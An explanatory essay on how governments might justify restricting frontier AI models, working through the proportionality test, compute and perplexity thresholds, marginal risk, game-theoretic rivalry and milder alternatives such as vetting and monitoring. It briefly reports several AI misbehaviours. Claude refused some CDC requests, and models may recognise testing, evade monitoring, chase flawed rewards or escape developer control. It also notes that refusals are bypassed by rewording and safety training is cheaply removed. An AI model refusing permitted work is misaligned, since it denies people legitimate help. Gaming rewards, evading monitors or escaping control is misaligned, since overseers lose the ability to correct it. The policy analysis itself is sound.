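# Justifying restrictions on frontier AI capabilities: procedure and reasons

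## What a restriction on AI capabilities is and what its justification must show

A capability restriction is a rule or order that limits what developers may train AI models to do, which models they may release, or who may use them. Governments have long placed similar limits on medicines, aircraft and dangerous germs. The United States began restricting AI in 2026, most visibly in June, when a government order took two models of the developer Anthropic offline for nearly three weeks. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so no federal statute written for AI sets out what officials must show before imposing such a restriction.

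Officials owe some justification for a restriction because people who would have used the model lawfully lose access to it, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Courts in many countries judge such measures by the four questions of the proportionality test, which are also a workable way to organize the arguments about AI.

### Frontier models

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. This definition excludes systems built for one task, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules. Such a program may be dangerous, but a narrower rule can deal with it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the term a "moving relative benchmark". As more capable models appear, a model can stop being a frontier model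 without becoming any less capable.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. A developer needs to know in advance whether a rule covers its model, and this definition will not settle that.

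Legislators therefore use proxies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how this proxy quickly became outdated. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from a new training method and from extra computing time spent on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the California threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers, identified, for instance, by their yearly spending on AI research.

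Two American measures from 2026 use other tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill still in committee in late November, would cover a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers it to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, the revenue test could leave out a new model just when its capabilities are least understood. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". This test comes closer to measuring danger, though only in one field, and outsiders cannot check where the threshold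 is. In October the framework for applying it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

### Four kinds of restriction

Limits on training take effect earliest. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants development to continue more slowly, as he argues in *We Must Pace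 the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposals, which Gupta summarised in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, include a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successor. On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

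Bans and delays on release keep a model from the public but still let the developer build it. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to lawmakers that, by CNA's account, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models alongside a duty of care for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Kill Switch Act covers models already in use. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to keep the technical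 means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident.

Limits on who may use a model are milder, at least formally. Under the June executive order, developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and to choose those partners with the government. That month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before opening it to everyone. But a limit on users can become a ban. The June order against Anthropic applied only to foreign nationals, but the company complied by switching the models off for all its customers, as Transformer reported in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

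A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before training, releasing or exporting a model. If the government instead has only a power to ban, the developer may go ahead until officials act. Anderljung and colleagues describe two kinds of licence. A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval, in which the maker must test a drug before selling it. A licence to develop would resemble the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States before anyone may test them. They saw a case for a licence to develop because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because developers often use a model internally, or let paid testers use it, well before the public does.

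The executive order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing system anyway, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank openly criticises the administration, but the GPT-5.6 episode partly supports this claim. A company delayed a general release until officials were satisfied, although no published rule required it to.

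### Restricting a capability and punishing a harmful use

Governments can also prosecute people who do harm with a model instead of restricting the model itself. The Federal Register text of the same executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many foreseeable harmful uses of AI are already crimes.

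A capability restriction burdens all users at once, most of whom had no harmful plans, whereas a prosecution burdens only a person who has done something and lets everyone else keep the tool. Removing only the harmful part of a capability is also hard, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. For example, the executive order treats advanced cyber capability as a security concern, but it also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered frontier models for their own defence.

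The evidence also differs. A prosecutor has to prove that something happened, whereas a regulator who restricts a capability has to predict what people would do with a model, or what the model would do by itself. If the restriction works, that prediction may never be tested.

A third option, between these two, is to fine developers who break safety standards. This holds the company responsible, not just the criminal, and it can apply before anyone is hurt, but the authority still acts only after the breach.

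### The case for acting before harm occurs

If punishment leaves so much more freedom, governments need a reason to intervene earlier instead of relying on it. By mid-2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had called for a licensing regime, and pollsters had asked Americans about prior approval of AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues cited both in their white paper and made a detailed case for early intervention on frontier models, based on three features of the technology.

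Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills have appeared suddenly, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as the white paper acknowledges. Even if they are not real, users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, by training it further on their own data, connecting it to tools, or telling it to reason step by step. Tests before release can therefore miss what the model will later be able to do.

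Misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. The harm also often depends on context that the developer cannot see. For example, people can use a model's copywriting skill for an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Capabilities also spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. After Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the model's files on public websites within a week. Imitation took longer. A rival took about seven months to surpass OpenAI's GPT-3, and an open copy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about two years.

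Together, the three features weaken the case for relying on punishment alone. A developer may release a capability without knowing it, the safeguards may fail, and by the time anyone notices, criminals or hostile governments that no court can reach may have copies. Relying on deterrence also means assuming that society can absorb the first offence, which is doubtful for an engineered disease.

Anderljung and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than their argument might suggest. They would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they thought that licensing the models of 2023 could well be excessive. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter version, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at that point. They also noted that some co-authors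 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said it was healthy to suspect bias for that reason. The suspicion has some basis, since regulation can entrench companies that are already large enough to comply.

The factual premise is stronger now than it was in 2023, when the models in public use did not appear to have capabilities of the severe kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose cyber capabilities set off the process that led to the June executive order. The third feature, however, can both support and weaken the case for a restriction. If rivals can match a capability within months, restricting one developer may delay its spread by only those months, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how defenders use it.

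### The four questions of the proportionality test

Suppose a town council closes an old stone bridge to lorries over ten tonnes. To justify the closure under the proportionality test, the council has to answer four questions.

A council that closes a bridge must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing a collapse, rather than an improper one, such as sending more customers to a councillor's petrol station. It must also have evidence that the danger is real, such as an engineer's report that the arch has cracked. The equivalent for AI is the danger finding, which is a regulator's conclusion, based on evidence, that a capability poses a risk serious enough to consider restricting it.

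The next stage is suitability, which is whether the measure would reduce the danger at all. The closure passes if heavy lorries are widening the crack, but fails if the river is washing out the foundations, because the bridge will then fall with or without lorries.

A restriction is necessary if no less burdensome measure would reduce the danger equally well. The council could instead install traffic lights that let one lorry cross at a time. If the engineer finds that a single lorry does no damage, the lights would protect the bridge just as well, and the closure is unnecessary. If the lights would leave a good part of the danger in place, the closure passes the necessity test.

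The last stage is balancing, which means judging whether the gain is worth the burden. The closure sends farmers on a forty-minute detour and slows the fire engine. A closure that passed the first three stages can still fail here if the chance of a collapse was tiny and the delay to the fire engine is likely to cause deaths.

The test began in the late nineteenth century, when German administrative courts, notably the Prussian higher administrative court, used it to limit the discretion that statutes gave to police officers. The Federal Constitutional Court later brought it into constitutional law and applied it to statutes that limit fundamental rights. Canada's Supreme Court adopted a version in 1986, in *R v Oakes*. European Union law has the four stages set out above, and the European Court of Human Rights also relies on proportionality when governments restrict rights. Australian judges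 have disagreed about the test's place in their constitution, and American courts have no general four-stage test of this kind for regulation. For a US order against an AI model, the test therefore serves as a standard for judging the government's reasons, whatever American law requires.

Lawyers use the word "proportionality" both for the whole sequence and for its last stage, also called proportionality in the strict sense. This causes confusion, because someone who calls a ban disproportionate may mean either that a milder measure would have worked as well or that the ban's harms outweigh its benefits, and the two complaints need different evidence. From here on, "proportionality test" means the whole sequence and "balancing" means the last stage.

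### What is in dispute

People who accept all four questions still disagree about how to apply them to AI. One dispute is over what must be shown. Unlike the visible crack in the bridge, the harm from a new model may have no precedent, and it is unclear how much evidence should be enough or which side should have to provide it.

Another question is whether necessity and balancing should stay separate stages. The European Court of Justice often merges them. Keeping them separate forces a regulator to examine milder measures before it appeals to the size of the catastrophe. If they are merged, the regulator can compare all the options at once, including those that protect a little less but impose a much smaller burden.

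The last question is whose values count. An engineer can estimate the chance that the bridge will fall, but that estimate does not determine what chance the town should accept. Somebody also has to choose the figures in Anthropic's draft bill, such as the 50 deaths and serious injuries above which a government may intervene, because no measurement of a model produces them. California's legislature used the number 50 to define catastrophic risk in SB 53, signed in September 2025, before Anthropic, a company that the federal rule would bind, proposed it.

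## Showing that a capability is dangerous and that restricting it would help

A regulator can prove that a model is dangerous and still have no good case for restricting it. If criminals can download an equally capable model elsewhere, switching this one off burdens its lawful users without protecting anyone. The regulator therefore needs separate evidence that the model is dangerous and that restricting it would help.

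### The evidence for a danger finding

Capability evaluations are the most direct evidence. Testers give a model a task that resembles part of a harmful project and record how far it gets. For hacking, the task may be to break into a simulated network, called a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a 32-step range named The Last Ones. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic said that such ranges contain weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software and reused credentials, and that one attack Mythos Preview completed would take an expert over ten hours.

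This is good evidence that the model can complete a long attack, but weaker evidence about harm. One success in ten attempts is enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it may not be enough if the first failure alerts the victim.

Evaluations can also miss dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, and he concedes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers may not yet be testing for the capabilities that emerge next. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. A legal threshold of 90% on that exam would soon have covered nearly every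 new model, strong or weak.

Incident reports describe what models have done in practice and can point to a cause. For example, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). A regulator will find a decision easier to defend if it is based on a real break-in rather than a simulation. But incident reports come too late to prevent the most severe harms, and a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe if few people have used it.

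To show from a test score or an incident that a capability is dangerous, the regulator must describe a path from the capability to the harm. In the cyber range case, a criminal group might get access to the model, find wordings that get around its refusals, choose a hospital with outdated software, and have the model work through the network until it can lock the patient records. The developer can dispute each step, and might argue that the group would need an expert anyway or that the hospital's backups would limit the damage. Writing the path down also helps at the later suitability stage, because it shows which step the restriction is supposed to block. How sure the regulator must be of each step is partly a value judgment.

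### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid is 2% with existing tools, and a new model would raise it to 3%. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, even if attackers would use it for every later attack. Restricting this model alone could lower the yearly chance by at most that one point, so estimating marginal risk also helps a regulator assess suitability.

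The estimate depends on the baseline. An open model is one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. It may refuse harmful requests when its developer publishes it, but users can remove the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The fair baseline is therefore what a determined person can make an open model do.

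A model's marginal risk can fall even if the model doesn't change. When Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, no other model had done so, and the regulator could compare it only with human experts and weaker tools. Once a freely available model can do the same, restricting Mythos Preview on this ground achieves little. A finding that a model is dangerous therefore needs a date and, presumably, a review.

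Comparing each model only with its predecessors can be misleading. If six developers release models one after another, and each adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, every release looks tolerable even though the chance rises from 2% to 8%. If two developers release equally capable models in the same week, each can argue that its own adds no risk because the other is available. Marginal risk seems the right measure for an order against a single model, but for a rule that covers all such models, the regulator should compare the risk with and without all of them.

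### Compute and capability thresholds

A finding about one model can support an order about that model, but a general rule needs a threshold. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26, as Toh and Jain note. Both thresholds were set to trigger extra duties, not to cap training compute.

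*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. The 10^24 limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used roughly 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they admit, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

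Compute has a practical advantage over every other measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and inspectors can track the specialised chips. But the link between compute and capability keeps shifting, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. The research group Epoch AI tries to estimate this effect from data on past models. The California threshold had this problem with o1-mini in 2024, and the problem now looks worse. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face,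 a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would burden only rivals. However, his disclosure covers only "most" models, so the very strongest could still exceed 10^26, as a commenter pointed out in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. If so, the old threshold still covers the strongest models but misses many just below them.

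Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set a floor, and that tests for dangerous capabilities should decide where the frontier tier begins. These tests cost more than measuring compute, but they track the danger much more closely. The June executive order uses a threshold of this kind, a classified cyber benchmark. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a limit on training has to rely at least partly on a proxy or on tests of earlier models. How much testing a regulator may demand is a matter for the necessity stage.

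### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different proxy, namely how well a model predicts text. Developers build a large model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. Perplexity measures what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers take text that the model has not seen, note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results over N tokens:

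log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower values are better. Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a value of 0.69 means about 50%.

OpenAI measures its models on its own code. By Pachocki's account, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged in models that scored below 0.8. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

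OpenAI adopted the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which described perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared thresholds. It said the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal is still unfinished, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date.

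Perplexity stays useful for longer than an exam does, and it can register progress that a compute count would miss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

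Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the values.

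| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, so the measure would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

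Kaplan also thinks that developers could game a limit by changing how they train a model so that its measured loss gets worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might miss a subtle change in how the developer splits text into tokens.

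A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier phase. If the rewards are flawed, the model may learn to maximize them instead of doing what people intended. The restriction could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

The two companies are closer than some of the coverage suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that his proposal neglects advances outside pretraining and that companies using different data are hard to compare. Kaplan wants to keep sharing loss figures and to add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies, since outsiders cannot otherwise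 check models that only staff can use. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still favour a perplexity limit because they think an imperfect standard can be a start.

Kaplan's data support using perplexity to choose which models to test closely, but undermine using it as proof of safety. Loss puts a lower bound on capability, so a model that crosses an agreed limit is probably strong enough to deserve close testing, but a model that stays within the limit may be just as strong. Perplexity is also not enough to show that a model is dangerous, because it measures text prediction and doesn't show how the model could cause any particular harm.

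### How a restriction can leave the danger in place

Suitability is easy to show in principle, because the regulator has to show only that the restriction would reduce the danger somewhat. Even a delay can be enough if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software. A restriction fails this test if the danger reaches people just as quickly by another route, or if the danger grows.

A restriction on an open model has to come before its weights are published to do much good. A company that hosts its own model can monitor users, block some of them, repair safeguards or switch the model off. Toh and Jain observe that a company loses all these options for every copy that someone has downloaded. An order issued after publication may stop further official downloads, but the existing copies will keep working.

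Algorithmic progress weakens a restriction more gradually. A compute cap blocks a capability only until researchers learn to produce it below the cap. This is why McCandlish's disclosure alarmed backslashN, who feared that the smaller computing clusters some proposed international agreements would leave unmonitored may soon be dangerous, or may be already. Scher and colleagues would also restrict certain kinds of AI research, and would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes caps on the computing used to run models as well as to train them. He argues that governments can enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. These proposals close some of the gaps, but they also show how much control a durable cap requires.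 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

A limit on training better models can also let unused progress build up. If developers keep discovering better methods during the limit, those methods could leak, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They do not think it defeats the case for slowing down, because the slowdown still gives people more time, and the overhang makes things worse overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good. The overhang is a reason to ask what will happen when a restriction ends, especially a temporary one.

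### Carlsmith's two countries

The problem is hardest when there are foreign rivals. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of an order that the rival leads. If both go slowly, the risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is between the other two in value.

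Whether a domestic restriction reduces risk can depend on how a rival country responds. Suppose a country would win an AI race without restraint, with the risk at 50%. Restraint would raise the risk to 60% if the rival rushed ahead and took the lead, but lower it to 10% if the rival also went slowly.

A regulator will not know which case applies, but it can use Carlsmith's figures to work out how likely the rival must be to reciprocate for restraint to reduce the risk of extinction. Let q be the probability that the rival goes slowly if your country does. The risk is 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.5q with restraint and 0.5 without it, so restraint reduces the risk whenever q is greater than 0.2. On these numbers, a one-in-four chance that the rival reciprocates would be enough for the restriction to pass the suitability stage. If your country might lose the race anyway, an even smaller chance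 would be enough.

Governments also care about who leads the world afterwards, so it matters whether restraint would serve their interests. In this example, extinction is worth 0 to your country, an order it leads is worth 1, and the shared order is worth m. If the rival is going slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9m, so going slowly is better if the shared order is worth more than about 56% as much as the one your country would lead. If the rival is rushing, your country does better to rush too, because a 50% chance of the order it prefers is better than a 40% chance of the rival's.

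This is why Carlsmith rejects the usual comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. His example is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each wants to hunt the stag only if the other will. The situation is stable if both countries go slowly or if both rush. The outcome can then depend on what each country expects the other to do, so a government that announces its rival will never slow down may help cause the race it predicted.

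Carlsmith does not claim that real governments face these numbers. If a rival thinks the danger is imaginary, it will rush whatever anyone else does, and the cooperative outcome is no longer possible. The example also concerns a loss of control that would kill everyone, including the system's developers. It applies less well to criminal hacking, where the country that develops a model may expect others to suffer most of the damage. Still, the example undermines the simple arguments that restraint at home always helps and that it is pointless without a treaty.

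### How quickly capabilities reach other developers

Evidence on the speed of leakage comes mostly from the gap between American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this estimate and adds perhaps two months, since American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. Scher and colleagues similarly think that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and that another developer might catch up a couple of years into an agreement between the two countries alone. These figures are for general capability and do not measure how soon a specific ability reappears after a government restricts it.

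If American developers slowed down, their lead over Chinese developers would probably not shrink at a steady rate, because Chinese developers learn from them. One way they learn is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the leading US companies' roughly sixteen-to-one advantage in computing should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of it. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese developers also benefit from stolen secrets and from training material that becomes cheaper after a few months. If American companies held back each new model for six months longer, their Chinese competitors would have to wait longer for something to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead, and that limits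 on computing would reduce but not eliminate it.

If that is right, a rival may slow down without agreeing to anything. This improves the prospects for restraint in Carlsmith's example only somewhat, because a competitor that falls behind for lack of models to copy is not necessarily being careful. The estimates could also change. Early evidence from Anthropic suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, Chinese developers will depend less on American releases, and an American slowdown will do less to slow them.

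There is also no agreement on how long a lead makes restraint safe. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure, a government can always say its lead is too short, and nobody can test the suitability argument against restriction.

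Restrictions on hacking would probably gain less time than the average lag implies. ChinaTalk's evidence suggests that Chinese developers have copied most, and come closest, in autonomous coding, which is also the skill needed to write attacks on software. Developers can hide a model's reasoning from users, but not the code it writes on users' machines. A competitor can train on that code and check it by running tests. An order against only one American company may gain even less time, because others could still develop the same ability.

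## Necessity: comparing the restriction with milder alternatives

A restriction can reduce a danger and still go further than it needs to, which is what the necessity stage checks. Let E be the share of the danger that a measure removes and B the burden it imposes. Measure M fails if some available alternative A is at least as effective and less burdensome:

E(A) ≥ E(M) and B(A) < B(M).

A restriction is necessary, in the sense used here, if nobody has found a less burdensome way to get the same protection. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning, that nothing else will do, so two very different measures can both pass. An alternative counts only if the regulator could adopt it with its legal powers, staff and technology. The comparison should count the burden on everyone the measure affects, since a rule that spares the developer by shifting work onto hospitals may not be milder overall.

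### Alternatives to suspending a model

In the earlier example of a criminal group using a model to attack a hospital, a regulator could suspend the model, but there are several ways to interrupt the attack while leaving the model on.

Under vetted access, the developer serves only customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as hospital security teams and software companies. The criminals then have to steal an account or recruit an insider to get access. The burden falls on those who have good reasons to use the model but cannot pass the check, often small firms and independent researchers. This burden can also exceed what the rule requires, as when Anthropic responded to the June order by cutting off everyone.

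Developers can also strengthen a model's safeguards, by training it to refuse more requests or by adding a separate program that blocks suspicious ones, but legitimate users then get refusals too. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

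With monitoring, anyone may use the model while the developer looks for signs of misuse and closes the accounts responsible. This works only if the developer can see what users do and step in. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitoring system that records a risk score for each prompt, but according to the same ruling, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot interrupt the model. Monitoring also tends to catch misuse only after it has begun, and it exposes every lawful user's work to inspection.

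In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and admits more users if nothing goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Officials can learn from real use while few people are able to use the model to do harm. But they will learn little about criminals from a month without incidents among a hundred trusted companies.

Finally, the developer can give defenders a head start, so that they can find and fix vulnerabilities in software before attackers get the model. This helps only organisations that install the fixes, and a hospital that still runs outdated software may be among the last to do so.

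All of these measures work only if the developer hosts the model, so for an open model the regulator has to make the comparison before the weights are released.

### A worked example

Suppose the regulator has three options and has estimated how much of the danger each would remove and how burdensome it would be, on a scale where suspension scores 100. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Share of the danger removed | Burden |
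|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 95% | 100 |
| Vetted access | 90% | 20 |
| Monitoring alone | 60% | 25 |

Monitoring alone fails the necessity test because vetted access removes more of the danger at a smaller burden. Vetted access passes because only suspension removes at least as much, and it imposes five times the burden. Suspension also passes because it removes 95% of the danger and neither alternative removes that much. To choose between vetted access and suspension, the regulator has to decide at the balancing stage whether five more points of protection are worth 80 more points of burden.

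A strict necessity test will seldom rule out suspension, the harshest option, because switching a model off usually removes at least as much of the danger as any way of leaving it on. The test mostly rules out poor partial measures.

The best chance of eliminating suspension is probably a combination of milder measures. Suppose the developer vets its customers and also monitors them. Vetting leaves 10% of the danger. If monitoring catches 60% of that remainder, the share that the package removes is

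1 − (0.10 × 0.40) = 0.96.

If the burdens are additive, the package removes 96% of the danger at a burden of 45, and suspension fails the necessity test. But people who get past the vetting are probably more skilled than the average criminal, so monitoring may catch less of what they do. If it catches only 40%, the package removes 94% of the danger and suspension passes. Suspension fails only if monitoring catches at least half of the danger that remains after vetting. The result can therefore depend on whether anyone proposes the package, and a developer that wants to keep its model online has good reason to propose it.

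### The test applied to evaluations

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works through the proportionality test for the duty to evaluate a model, but does not discuss restrictions on releasing or using one. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately, which limits the tests the European AI Office can demand. The article grew out of workshops that the office convened, and its two lead authors work there, though they write in a personal capacity.

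An evaluation has to be suitable before anyone compares it with others, meaning that it must provide a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues give four criteria for suitability. The evaluation should be realistic, so a hacking test should include noisy inputs, incomplete information and human behaviour. It should be sensitive enough to detect a real change in the model's performance, which it cannot do if every model scores close to zero or the maximum. It should be specific, measuring abilities that matter for the harm in question, such as a step in an attack. It should also be rigorous, which covers validity, reliability and technical standards. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the article sets no threshold for meeting it.

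The burden of an evaluation depends on how intrusive it is, for example whether testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to disrupt its deployment. It also depends on how much computing power, time and staff are needed to develop and run the evaluation.

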